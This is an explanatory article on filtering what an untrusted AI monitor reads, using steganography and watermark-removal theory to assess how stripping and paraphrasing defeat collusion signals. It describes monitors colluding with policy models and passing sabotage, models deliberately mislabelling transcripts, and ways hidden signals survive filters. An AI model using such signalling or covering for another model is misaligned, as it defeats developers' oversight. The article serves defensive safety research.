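# Filtering what an untrusted AI monitor sees: redaction and paraphrasing against collusion signals

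## How one AI model checks another, and why its input is filtered

In AI monitoring, one AI model, called the monitor, reads the work of another, called the policy model, and scores how suspicious it looks. Companies that run AI agents, which are models that write code, send messages and operate software with little supervision, rely on monitoring because the agents produce far more than people can read. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran such a system for five months on tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents at work.

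The monitor is often closely related to the policy model, and is sometimes an exact copy. If the two share an aim that their developers would reject, the monitor could recognise bad work and pass it anyway. A collusion signal is any feature of the text that prompts the monitor to do this because of the shared aim. It might be a mark that the policy model left on purpose, or just a style that reveals which model wrote the text. An input filter removes or rewrites material before the monitor reads it, in the hope that the signal disappears and the evidence of wrongdoing stays.

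### From output to human review

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a slow database query. The agent returns a patch with code comments and a note explaining the change. The patch fixes the query but also switches off a security log. The output first goes to the input filter, which might delete the comments and the note. The monitor then receives the user's request, the filtered output, and its own instructions, and returns a suspicion score.

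The score is often a number from 0 to 100. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weaker models monitoring stronger ones, uses a typical scale in which 100 means the monitor is certain that the agent did something unacceptable, 0 means it is certain that the agent did nothing suspicious, and 50 means it has no idea. One can read the number as the probability that the agent misbehaved, so scores of exactly 0 or 100 should be rare. Collusion is possible because the score is text the monitor writes, and it need not match what the monitor has worked out about the patch.

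The developer compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 60, a patch that scores 72 goes to a person and a patch that scores 45 goes through. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless work. The share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags is its false-positive rate. A developer can fix that rate in advance by running the monitor on ordinary work and choosing a threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that a monitor can be moved to a new task in this way, by resetting the threshold on that task's honest traffic, without any examples of collusion. This controls only the false-positive rate, so the developer still needs harmful examples to measure how much harm the monitor catches.

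A deployed system shows how large the tradeoff between false alarms and missed dangers can be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run, in place of a human. Its first stage errs toward blocking, stopping 8.5% of harmless actions and missing 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage rereads only what the first one flagged, reasoning step by step. That cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The false-positive figure comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so it amounts to about nine misses.

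People review last and see very little of the material that the monitors check. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a monitor for employees' use of the coding agent that raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April, according to Anthropic's risk update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic, a second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

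An output that the monitor flags may still not reach a researcher. Mythos Preview, for example, twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor correctly flagged both incidents, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher's attention, probably because its second stage concentrates on more serious kinds of risk. Outputs that the monitor scores low never enter the queue at all.

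### Why use a monitor that might collude

A developer could avoid this problem by monitoring only with a trusted model, meaning one it is confident will not collude. Trusted models are usually weaker, because it is easier to be confident about a model that could not deceive successfully if it tried. An untrusted monitor may be honest, but it is capable enough that its developers cannot rule out deliberate cooperation with the policy model.

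The argument for using an untrusted monitor is that weaker models miss things. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions, and the bigger models were generally more accurate. Judging answers about a short story is very different from auditing code, but the same reasoning applies. If a flaw shows only when four files are read together, the monitor must be able to keep track of all four. Each new policy model increases the capability a monitor needs, while the trusted model's capability stays the same.

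In a hypothetical example, a policy model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 8 of the 10. It also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of 2%, so people review about 28 in all. The monitor is useful here because people find 80% of the harmful outputs while reading under 3% of the total.

Now suppose the monitor passes harmful work whenever it sees a signal, and the policy model puts the signal in all ten harmful outputs. The monitor catches none of them but still flags the same 20 harmless outputs, so the reviewers' queue shrinks only from 28 to 20. Nobody knows beforehand how many outputs are harmful, so the smaller queue looks like good behaviour by the policy model. The developer's tests don't reveal the problem either, because they use known bad examples that other models or people wrote without the signal. In those tests, the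 monitor still catches 80% of the bad examples at a 2% false-positive rate.

Reading a random sample of the work that passed would help somewhat, because the sample does not depend on the monitor's scores. But a random 50 of the 1,000 outputs would include at least one of the ten harmful ones only about 40% of the time, and the reader would still have to notice what was wrong with it. If the policy model misbehaves once in 100,000 outputs, sampling at this rate is close to useless.

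A weaker, trusted monitor might catch, say, 4 of the 10 harmful outputs. The untrusted monitor catches 8 when it is honest and none when it colludes, so on average it does better unless the chance of collusion exceeds one half. This average overstates its value, because when the monitor colludes, the policy model also has aims worth hiding. The harmful outputs are then likely to be sabotage rather than mistakes, so the monitor catches nothing when catching them matters most. Running both monitors limits the loss but produces two sets of false alarms. An input filter is an attempt to keep most of the 8 catches while preventing collusion from reducing them to zero.

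Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to score safety tests of Opus 4.6. It trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reading their outputs, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved consistently in real use. This is decent evidence that a monitor is not lenient all the time, but much weaker evidence that it does not become lenient when a rare cue appears.

### Three causes of leniency

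A monitor can pass bad work because the model that wrote it sent the monitor a message, because the monitor recognises the work of a copy of itself, or because the monitor is biased, without any plan to collude. The visible result each time is a low suspicion score for a bad patch, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

A deliberate message requires the most of both models. The policy model has to put a signal in its output, expecting the monitor to share its aim and act on the signal, and the monitor has to notice it, understand it and misreport. This remains a concern about future models. Anthropic considered the possibility for Mythos Preview because other Claude models had graded and monitored it throughout its training and evaluation. It judged collusion unlikely. Its staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts and saw no warning signs of intentional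 tampering. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that do not rely on a model's scores. They also ran small tests in which a monitor had a motive to overlook the bad behaviour of another instance of the same model, and again saw nothing worrying.

The hand-reading is the stronger evidence here. The company says that the tests were small, that a model wrote the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and that another Claude model did most of the grading. The finding also covers only one model at one time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though that rating covers much more than collusion.

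In a set of case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. This suggests that current models can misreport on purpose when labelling, at least in a staged scenario. Deliberate misreporting is one ingredient of collusion, but coordinating with another model through a signal would require more.

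A monitor can recognise a copy of itself without any deliberate signal, because the patch it reads is written the way it would have written it. Mahbub and Feng measured this kind of recognition in five current-style judges, although the models are well behind today's best. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival answer was right, and separately asked the judge which answer it thought it had written. Recognising an answer as its own correlated with preferring it, at 0.63. The strongest judge, DeepSeek-V3, was more accurate overall than the smaller Llama-4 model, but on these cases it was less accurate than both Llama-4 models. Choosing a monitor by its average accuracy is therefore risky, because a copy of the policy model may be least accurate on the errors it is meant to catch.

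AI models can recognize their own writing and tend to prefer it. Strategic collusion, where a monitor infers that a copy of itself wrote the work and covers for it because their aims coincide, is still conjecture. Nobody has shown it in ordinary current models.

Ordinary bias can arise even without a preference for a particular style. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found across ten models that a monitor tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the monitor's own. They think it unlikely that this bias has the same causes as collusion between scheming models. They conclude that showing a model is not scheming does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that such failures are not decisive evidence of scheming.

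The two measured causes matter more than the unmeasured one to a developer deciding whether to use a filter. Hiding who wrote an output could make a monitor more accurate today, even if models never send each other secret messages.

There are three main filters:

- Surface stripping removes formatting, layout, comments and similar features by fixed rules.
- Paraphrasing has a model restate the output in other words while keeping its meaning.
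- Withholding provenance means not telling the monitor who produced the output, in what setting and for what task.

### Changing the evidence or changing the instructions

Filtering a monitor's input takes more work than telling the monitor to be strict, which developers also do. *Back to Basics*, for example, instructs the monitor to judge code by what it does rather than how the agent labels it, and to treat benign framing as unreliable. Such instructions can help a monitor that is trying to do its job, but a colluding monitor can ignore them and follow the agent's signal instead. A filter works without the monitor's cooperation because the monitor cannot respond to a signal it never received.

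Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for honest monitors too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its auto mode, the classifier had identified the danger but taken a remark by the user as permission. The engineers tried rewording the prompt, but every version they tried did more harm than good. Changing the input worked better. The system deletes the agent's prose and the results its tools return, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the bare actions. This is meant to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and to keep out hostile instructions from files and web pages. When the engineers put the deleted material back, performance on the 52 real cases dropped. They suspect that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame what it did.

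The rewording and the stripping were aimed at different faults, so the comparison between them is not clean. Khullar and colleagues made a cleaner one. They held an action fixed and changed only the sentence stating who had written it, and a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the action appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done.

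Unlike a prompt, a filter also takes information away from an honest monitor. For example, the auto mode classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. Filters of this sort also cannot prevent collusion in which the misbehaviour itself is the cue. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) describes a model trained to cover for its own copy's misbehaviour without any signal passing between them. A filter that removed the misbehaviour would leave the monitor with nothing to flag.

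## What changing a message can remove: the theory of hidden signals

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. It conceals the existence of the secret message, while encryption conceals only the content. Formal study of steganography began in 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a code, so they must hide the plan in letters about something else.

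The problem came from arms control, as Anderson and Petitcolas explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report certain facts, such as how many missiles there were, but not where they were. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle out forbidden data. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons describes one way to hide such data, using bits in an authenticated message that serve only to prove who sent it. The sender can give up part of that proof and use those bits for a secret without changing the open message. In general, hiding a message requires choices that the sender can make freely without changing what the open message conveys.

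A passive warden only reads the letters. In computer networks, according to *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021), he might look for odd statistics or behaviour in the traffic. An active warden alters the letters, whether or not he suspects anything. Twentieth-century postal censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. Presumably the exact word had carried a message, which the censor destroyed without knowing what it was.

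In AI monitoring, the policy model corresponds to Alice, the monitor to Bob, and the input filter to the active warden. A program that scanned outputs for hidden codes would be a passive warden. A passive warden has to notice a signal, but an active warden only has to make it useless, even if he never learns whether there was one.

The comparison is importantly loose because the monitor, unlike Bob, also works for the prison by judging what Alice wrote. The warden in the original problem could garble half of every letter without losing anything he cared about, but a filter has to leave enough of the output for an honest monitor to find what is wrong with it.

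### How much of a message its reader needs

In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) called this limit minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of fidelity that still serves legitimate users but destroys covert messages. They built an active warden into a network firewall, where it altered internet traffic in real time. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team developed such wardens, describes the aim as keeping the overt communication while removing extraneous or ambiguous information.

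How well this works depends on what carries the message. Internet traffic is a structured carrier, because published rules define what each part of a data packet does. Suppose the rules include a field that every receiver must ignore, so a sender could put anything in it. If the warden sets that field to zero in every packet, legitimate users get the same service as before and the field carries nothing. He does not need to know the code, or whether anyone was using one. Fisk and colleagues conclude that well-known semantics of this kind give high assurance that a warden can completely eliminate certain covert channels. Other channels can remain. For example, changing a field does not remove a message that Alice sends through the timing of her packets.

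An image is an unstructured carrier. No rules define which changes leave it the same image, so the warden adds noise up to the point where people would object. Any signal that survives that much noise gets through. Noise is unsuitable for structured carriers such as network packets, because a single random change to a packet's address sends the packet to the wrong computer.

Code is closer to the structured kind. A programming language's definition determines what a program does, and in most languages comments and spacing don't affect it. A filter could delete the comments, rename the local variables in order of appearance and print the result in a fixed layout. Versions of a patch that differ only in these ways would then come out identical. Anderson and Petitcolas call a set of versions with the same meaning or effect an equivalence class. If a patch has eight equivalent versions, the choice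 among them can carry three bits, because 2³ = 8. Once the filter reduces all eight to one, the choice carries zero bits, even if the filter's designer never thought of the signaling code being used.

The guarantee covers only the equivalences that the filter can recognize. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a software author who marks a program by swapping pieces of code for equivalent ones, and a pirate who tries to remove the mark in the same way. If the pirate's tool recognizes every equivalence the author used, it may block the channel completely. If the author's tool is better, some of the mark survives. Computability theory rules out a perfect tool, because no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. So if a policy model can choose between two quite different correct algorithms, no layout rule will remove that choice.

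The monitor also needs information that the compiler ignores. Comments don't affect what a patch does when it runs, but an honest monitor could use a mismatch between a comment and the code, such as a line that is labeled harmless but switches off a security log. The filter can completely close the channel that runs through comments by removing them all, but this also deletes the evidence.

For prose the assurance is much weaker. A filter could change "is able to" into "can" wherever it occurs, which removes that one choice, but there is no agreed definition of when two paragraphs mean the same thing. A writer can hide a code in the order of the points, the emphasis and what is left out, and these can also be part of what an honest reader needs to know. A developer can get something like a guarantee for parts of a coding agent's patch, because code has strict semantics, but can usually only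 make a hidden message less reliable in the note that explains the patch.

### Why noise weakens a channel without closing it

Where a filter cannot reduce all the versions to one, it can still change the wording unpredictably. Information theory describes how much this helps in a simple case. Suppose that a hidden message is a string of 0s and 1s, that each digit depends on one choice of wording, and that the filter flips each digit with probability p, independently of the others. The capacity of this channel is the largest number of message bits per digit that the sender can get through with as few errors as he likes, provided that he can use long enough strings. It is

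C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the binary entropy, measures in bits how uncertain the reader is about whether the filter flipped a given digit. At p = 0.11, its two terms are about 0.35 and 0.15, so H is about 0.5 and the capacity is also about 0.5 bit. The sender then needs roughly twice as many digits as without the filter to get the same message through. At p = 0.5, H is exactly 1 and the capacity is zero. Each digit that arrives is random and independent of the digit sent, so by the data-processing inequality the monitor cannot recover the lost information through any later processing.

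| Share of digits flipped (p) | Capacity in bits per digit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the filter flips every digit, but the whole message survives because a reader who knows this can flip them all back. Similarly, a rewriter that always makes the same substitutions could change every sentence in a note and remove nothing, as long as different originals still lead to different results. The number of words a filter changes is therefore a poor measure of how well it works.

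Even a capacity as small as 0.03 bits per digit could be enough for collusion, which might need only one bit for a whole output, meaning "pass this". Suppose the policy model repeats that bit in 101 places and the filter flips each copy with probability 0.4. A monitor that takes the majority value still reads the bit correctly about 98% of the time. Long outputs give the policy model more places to repeat the bit, so a filter that works on a short answer may fail on a large patch.

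Unlike this channel, a model that rewrites text may change some features almost every time and others almost never, and its changes depend on one another. The formula is a guide to how a signal fades as noise increases, but it is not suited to predicting how much of a signal a given paraphraser will remove.

Anderson and Petitcolas reach a similar conclusion for a warden who has to keep his changes small. They suppose that he and Alice can each alter at most one bit in every k, since more changes would make the letters unusable. Alice spreads each hidden digit over k bits whose positions he does not know. His random changes corrupt most of the digits, but when k is large about 1/e of them, or 37%, survive, and error correction lets the recipient recover the message.

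### What a shared secret changes

In that example, the warden does not know where to look. Most results on active wardens depend on whether Alice and Bob share a secret key, which is private information they agreed on before their arrest.

If they do share one, they have the advantage in theory. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn first consider a passive warden. They prove that Alice can send hidden messages that no efficient warden can tell apart from ordinary traffic, provided that ordinary traffic is varied enough and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. The result is a good argument for filtering a monitor's input instead of just scanning it for codes, because a scan may find nothing even when hidden messages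 are present.

The same paper also covers a warden who can alter messages within limits, such as changing at most 1% of the bits. The result depends on δ, an upper bound on the probability that an altered message could equally have come, by permitted changes, from a different message drawn at random. If Alice repeats each hidden digit n times and sends l digits, the probability that her message fails is at most about l × δⁿ, plus a tiny term for the chance of breaking the cryptography. With δ = 0.25, ten repetitions and a single digit, that is about one in a million, even if the warden makes every change he is allowed to make.

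The result relies on the strong assumptions that Alice and Bob have the shared key and a perfect source of ordinary messages, which they can sample as often as they like. Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of all their constructions. They also describe their most general robust scheme as apparently impractical and offer it as a proof that such schemes are possible. A language model is a better source of ordinary messages than most, since anyone with access can sample from it repeatedly. The theorem does not address whether a model could do the equivalent privately while writing a single patch.

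The limit on the warden is essential too. Without it, he could replace each letter with a new, ordinary one, which would destroy any hidden information. Similarly, in monitoring, a trusted model could ignore the policy model's patch and write its own. No signal could survive that, but the monitor would be checking the wrong patch. Any useful filter must preserve something of the original, so it is limited in the same way as the warden.

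The warden does much better when the sender and receiver share no key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, show that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text or data that hides the message. Ignoring constants, that would be about 100 errors in 10,000 places (1%), but about 1,000 in a million (0.1%), so the warden needs to change a smaller share of the text when the message is spread over more of it. The law applies even to one short message, and even if the warden has to place errors at random.

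*Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, an earlier paper by Craver, Li and Yu, helps explain why. It considers a channel in which everything Alice sends has to look like random coin flips. Each hidden message corresponds to a large set of strings, and Alice has to choose evenly from the whole set, because favoring the strings that best survive tampering would give her away. Most strings in such a large set lie close to its edge, so flipping one or two well-chosen bits is usually enough to turn one message into another. With a shared key, Alice can hide error correction under encryption, which largely removes the problem. Li and Craver state that their law does not apply when the two sides already share a key.

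It is unclear which of these results applies to a policy model and its monitor. Two copies of one model have no agreed key, but they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Any private association that both copies learned could partly serve as a key. However, the developer also has the weights and can run the monitor on altered inputs as many times as it likes, which Willie the warden could never do with Bob. Models from two unrelated companies are closer to the case without a key, although their training data may overlap heavily. When the monitor is a copy of the policy model, the cautious assumption is that they share a key.

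### Erasing a mark in small steps

Research on watermarks has produced the most general result about erasing an unknown signal from a model's output. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text so that a detector with the right key can recognise it. For instance, the model might slightly favour a secret, changing list of words. The developer corresponds to Alice, and the person trying to remove the mark corresponds to the warden.

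Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the text. The assumptions are:

- Quality oracle: the attacker can check how good any response to the prompt is.
- Perturbation oracle: the attacker can make random changes to a response that have at least some fixed chance of keeping its quality. Repeating these changes also has to be able to lead from any good response to any other, without getting stuck in a cycle.

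The attacker starts with the watermarked text and makes a small change, such as replacing a few words. If the new text is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries another. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all sufficiently good responses, regardless of the starting text. Since the attacker never used the key, the final text is independent of it, and the detector will flag that text no more often than it flags unwatermarked text.

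In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false-positive rate, so a 10% rate gives 45%. The factor of one half appears because this version requires the walk to work only for responses of at least median quality. A stronger version, which also covers weaker responses, brings the probability close to 1 − ε. The number of steps depends on the mixing time, which is how long the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. The theorem gives no useful limit on the mixing time for real text.

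Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three published watermarks in 200-token news passages from the model Llama 2 (a token is a word or part of one). A smaller model proposed the changes, and a third model scored the quality. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to between 0.7 and 1.7, all below the usual threshold for detection. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1 and rated the originals only slightly better, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09.

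Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions directly in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To see whether the walk removes all traces of the original text, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them many times and asked a model which of the two the result had come from. A walk had up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document. If the walk had mixed well, the answers would have been no better than guesses. Llama 3.1 identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o identified it in 49 of those 53, and a third model identified it in the last four, so every altered text could still be traced.

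The quality oracle also did poorly, with the best automated judge scoring an F1 of 77.4% against human ratings (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds). Errors of this size build up over hundreds of steps. Across three watermarks and seven kinds of edit, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. That figure fell to 10.5% after people checked whether the quality had survived.

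The results behind these averages varied widely. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed the watermark of one scheme in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review, while changing single words never removed the watermark of another. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three watermarks, used a small group of volunteers as reviewers and lacked the resources to run much longer walks. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and better ones might guide the attack more successfully.

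The experiments found that every text kept traces of its origin, yet a quarter of the attacks removed the watermark. A watermark can therefore disappear long before the walk removes all traces of the starting text. The tracing test shows that the proof's idealised conditions did not hold in these experiments, but it is weaker evidence that watermarks are hard to remove. The remaining traces are a concern for anyone trying to stop a monitor from recognising a copy's work, although the test involved choosing between two candidate originals, which is easier than recognising an author with no original to compare.

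Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small steps can reach every good response. Turning one good story into a completely different one might require passing through muddled mixtures of the two, which the quality check would reject. Good responses would then fall into separate groups that small steps cannot connect. This is probably a bigger problem for code than for prose, since a program halfway between two working algorithms usually does not work.

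### When the signal is part of the meaning

The attacker in the watermarking result does not need to know the scheme, and this is the part that carries over best to collusion signals. A developer who filters a monitor's input does not know what signal to look for either, but unpredictable changes, each one checked, can gradually remove a signal that nobody has identified. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker can also be much weaker than the model that wrote the text, which is encouraging for a developer who wants a trusted model to do the rewriting.

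However, the attack's check is a problem for a filter because it tests for quality and not for meaning. In the paper's example, an essay can be replaced by any other that would earn the same grade. But a monitor needs to see what the policy model actually did. Suppose the filter performed this walk on the database patch that also switches off a security log. It might end at a patch that speeds up the query equally well but leaves the log on. The monitor would correctly approve this new patch, and the original would go into use.

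The obvious fix is to accept only changes that preserve the meaning, so that the walk can reach only texts that mean the same as the original. With enough steps, it could still remove a signal carried by anything that varies among those texts, such as the choice of synonyms. But it can never remove a signal that all of them share, so the theorem doesn't help with a signal that is part of the meaning.

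Steganographers call this kind of signal a supraliminal channel, one that carries its message in content that a warden can rarely alter. Craver and colleagues give the example of a very short message encoded as the subject of a picture, which remains the same however grainy the picture becomes. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a message encoded in the places that a short story mentions and the order in which they appear. A censor would have to rework the plot to remove it. In a coding agent's output, the equivalent could be the approach it takes to a problem or, as with the model trained to cover for its own copy, the misbehaviour itself. The more faithfully a rewriter preserves what the patch does, the more reliably it will preserve such a signal.

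Signals of this kind have some limits. Li and Craver doubt that supraliminal channels are physically realisable, since without a key even very robust channels become more vulnerable as the surrounding data grows. The task also limits these signals. A request for the single correct answer to a set of equations, in a prescribed format, leaves no choice among good answers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody could watermark such a response. Most requests to a coding agent are far more open than that, and even where only one good answer exists, a policy model can still signal by giving a bad one.

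The watermarking theorem does not cover self-recognition either. It applies to signals that depend on a random key, which lets a watermark's designers guarantee few false alarms. A model's habitual style comes from training and has no key. It may show in thousands of small features, some closely tied to the text's meaning. A monitor that recognises its own style is more like a program that tries to detect AI-written text, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly distinguish such programs from watermarks.

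A watermark detector is also fixed in advance, whereas a pair of models might adapt to the filter. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* describes network channels that adjust automatically to get past new filters. If developers trained a policy model with a filter in place and rewarded it whenever the monitor approved its work, training could favour whatever signals the filter leaves intact. Developers would then have to retest the filter on the newly trained model, preferably with a measure such as the steganographic gap, which compares how useful a text is to a reader who can decode a hidden message and to one who cannot.

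## Removing formatting and other surface features

Stripping surface features is the simplest input filter, because a short program can do it without a second model. The program takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and cannot follow instructions hidden in the text. Prose and code need different rules, because a rule that is safe for one can damage the other.

### Stripping prose

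The filter first standardizes the characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has different numbers for characters that look alike, such as an ordinary space and a non-breaking one. A standard procedure called NFKC converts many of these variants to a single form. It leaves some invisible characters in place and keeps the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as different letters, so the filter needs extra rules for those. NFKC can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 10² into 102.

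Next, the filter collapses repeated spaces and removes indentation, link addresses and the formatting of headings, bullets and bold type, but keeps the words a reader would see. Finally, it puts everything in lower case and deletes punctuation, symbols and emojis.

The final step, removing punctuation, is much too harsh for some of what a coding agent writes. The command "rm -rf ./tmp" deletes one temporary folder, while "rm -rf / tmp" tries to delete everything on the machine. Without punctuation, both become "rm rf tmp". This goes past minimal requisite fidelity, because an honest monitor can no longer see the danger. Removing punctuation is suitable only for ordinary sentences, and even there it deletes decimal points and minus signs. Removing layout is safer, although a list's indentation may show which steps depend on which condition.

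### Stripping code

For code, the filter uses a parser to turn the source text into a tree that records the program's structure without its spacing. The filter deletes the comments, renames the variables consistently (v1, v2 and so on) and prints the tree in one standard style.

The original patch is still deployed, so a mistake in the filter cannot break the product, but it can lead the monitor to judge a different program from the one that will run. The filtering steps differ in how well they preserve the program's behaviour and in what they hide.

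| Step | Does the program behave the same? | What a reviewer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Print in one style | Yes, unless the program inspects its own source text | Signs of copying, such as a pasted block in another style |
| Delete comments | Usually, but some comments are instructions to tools | Stated intentions, and mismatches between comment and code |
| Rename local variables | Yes, unless something looks them up by name at run time | Clues to what each value is for |
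| Rename functions or settings that other files use | Only if the filter changes every use | Links to the rest of the software |

In Go, for instance, a comment can determine whether the compiler includes a file. Python's docstrings look like comments, but a running program can read them. A filter that strips comments should use a list of such exceptions.

A patch is also only a fragment of a file and often doesn't parse on its own, so the filter has to reconstruct the whole file before and after the change, strip both versions and compare them again. If it numbers variables in order of appearance, one new variable near the top renumbers all the others, and the monitor sees hundreds of changes that nobody made. The filter can avoid this by giving existing variables the same numbers in both versions.

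In the database patch that switches off a security log, the harmful line might be "audit_enabled = False". If that name is local, the filter renames it, and the monitor sees "v7 = False" and has to work out what v7 controls. If the name is a setting that other files use, the filter has to leave it alone, and the honest monitor keeps its best clue. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) explains that renaming is a standard technique of code obfuscation, which aims to make programs harder to understand while preserving what they do, so a filter that renames variables also makes the code harder for the monitor to understand.

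### How much of a model's identity survives in prose

Stripping surface features closes some channels completely, such as one that uses the number of spaces between words. It does much less to hide which model wrote the text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell which model wrote each response, and tested it on prompts it had not trained on. Guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

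The classifier used four kinds of feature, separately and together:

- Behavioural features cover length, layout, punctuation and repetition.
- Stylometric features cover variety of vocabulary and patterns of grammar.
- Lexical features record which words, word pairs and short strings of letters appear.
- Semantic features come from an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers with which another model represents roughly what a text means.

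They stripped the responses in stages. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences or the whole response, then stripped the paraphrased versions too. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Version of the text | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.42 | 60.72 | 80.07 | 66.04 | 81.41 |
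| Ends trimmed | 48.78 | 58.93 | 76.27 | 60.81 | 76.14 |
| Layout also removed | 41.88 | 56.34 | 72.48 | 56.23 | 71.86 |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.59 | 49.62 | 67.76 | 50.94 | 67.04 |
| A third paraphrased | 50.86 | 58.20 | 74.42 | 63.69 | 77.85 |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.12 | 53.32 | 68.18 | 57.81 | 71.86 |
| A third paraphrased, then stripped | 24.48 | 46.51 | 61.01 | 47.51 | 61.47 |
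| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.08 | 41.79 | 53.94 | 41.90 | 55.87 |

Full stripping lowered the combined accuracy by about 14 points. More than 5 of those came from the first stage, which cut up to 15 words from each end of the response, and about 9 came from the normalisation itself. The trimming removes clues to the model's identity because models tend to open and close in recognisable ways. But a developer would hardly want it in a filter, since the last sentence of an agent's note might be where the agent admits a problem.

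Behavioural features lost the most, unsurprisingly, since many of them count the headings and commas that the filter deletes. The rest mainly measure length and repetition, which still identified the model about twice as often as chance. Lexical features, which capture the exact words, were far more revealing, and after full stripping they did slightly better alone than all four kinds together.

Full paraphrasing barely affected the behavioural features because GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the length and the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists. Stripping removes that arrangement but keeps the words. The two filters seem to remove largely separate information. Stripping alone lowered the classifier's score by 14.4 points and full paraphrasing alone by 9.6, while using both lowered it by 25.5, slightly more than the sum. A developer who already uses one filter therefore has good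 reason to add the other. Even with both filters, the classifier identified the right model out of eight more than half the time.

The result depends on the length of the text and on what the task allows. With both filters applied, accuracy was about 22% on 50 words from the start or middle of a long response, about 27% on 50 words from the end, and about 50% on the full response. A short note on a small patch may therefore reveal little compared with a long report.

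Some tasks also leave less room for a model's habits to show. In another test, Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on raw responses to a fourth. It was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice, but only 36% of the time on rewriting a given passage and 39% on combining supplied notes. Each figure rests on only 40 prompts, and accuracy varied widely between models. The classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to the task of combining notes. A developer therefore cannot assume that its own model will be hard to recognise on a narrow task just because most others are.

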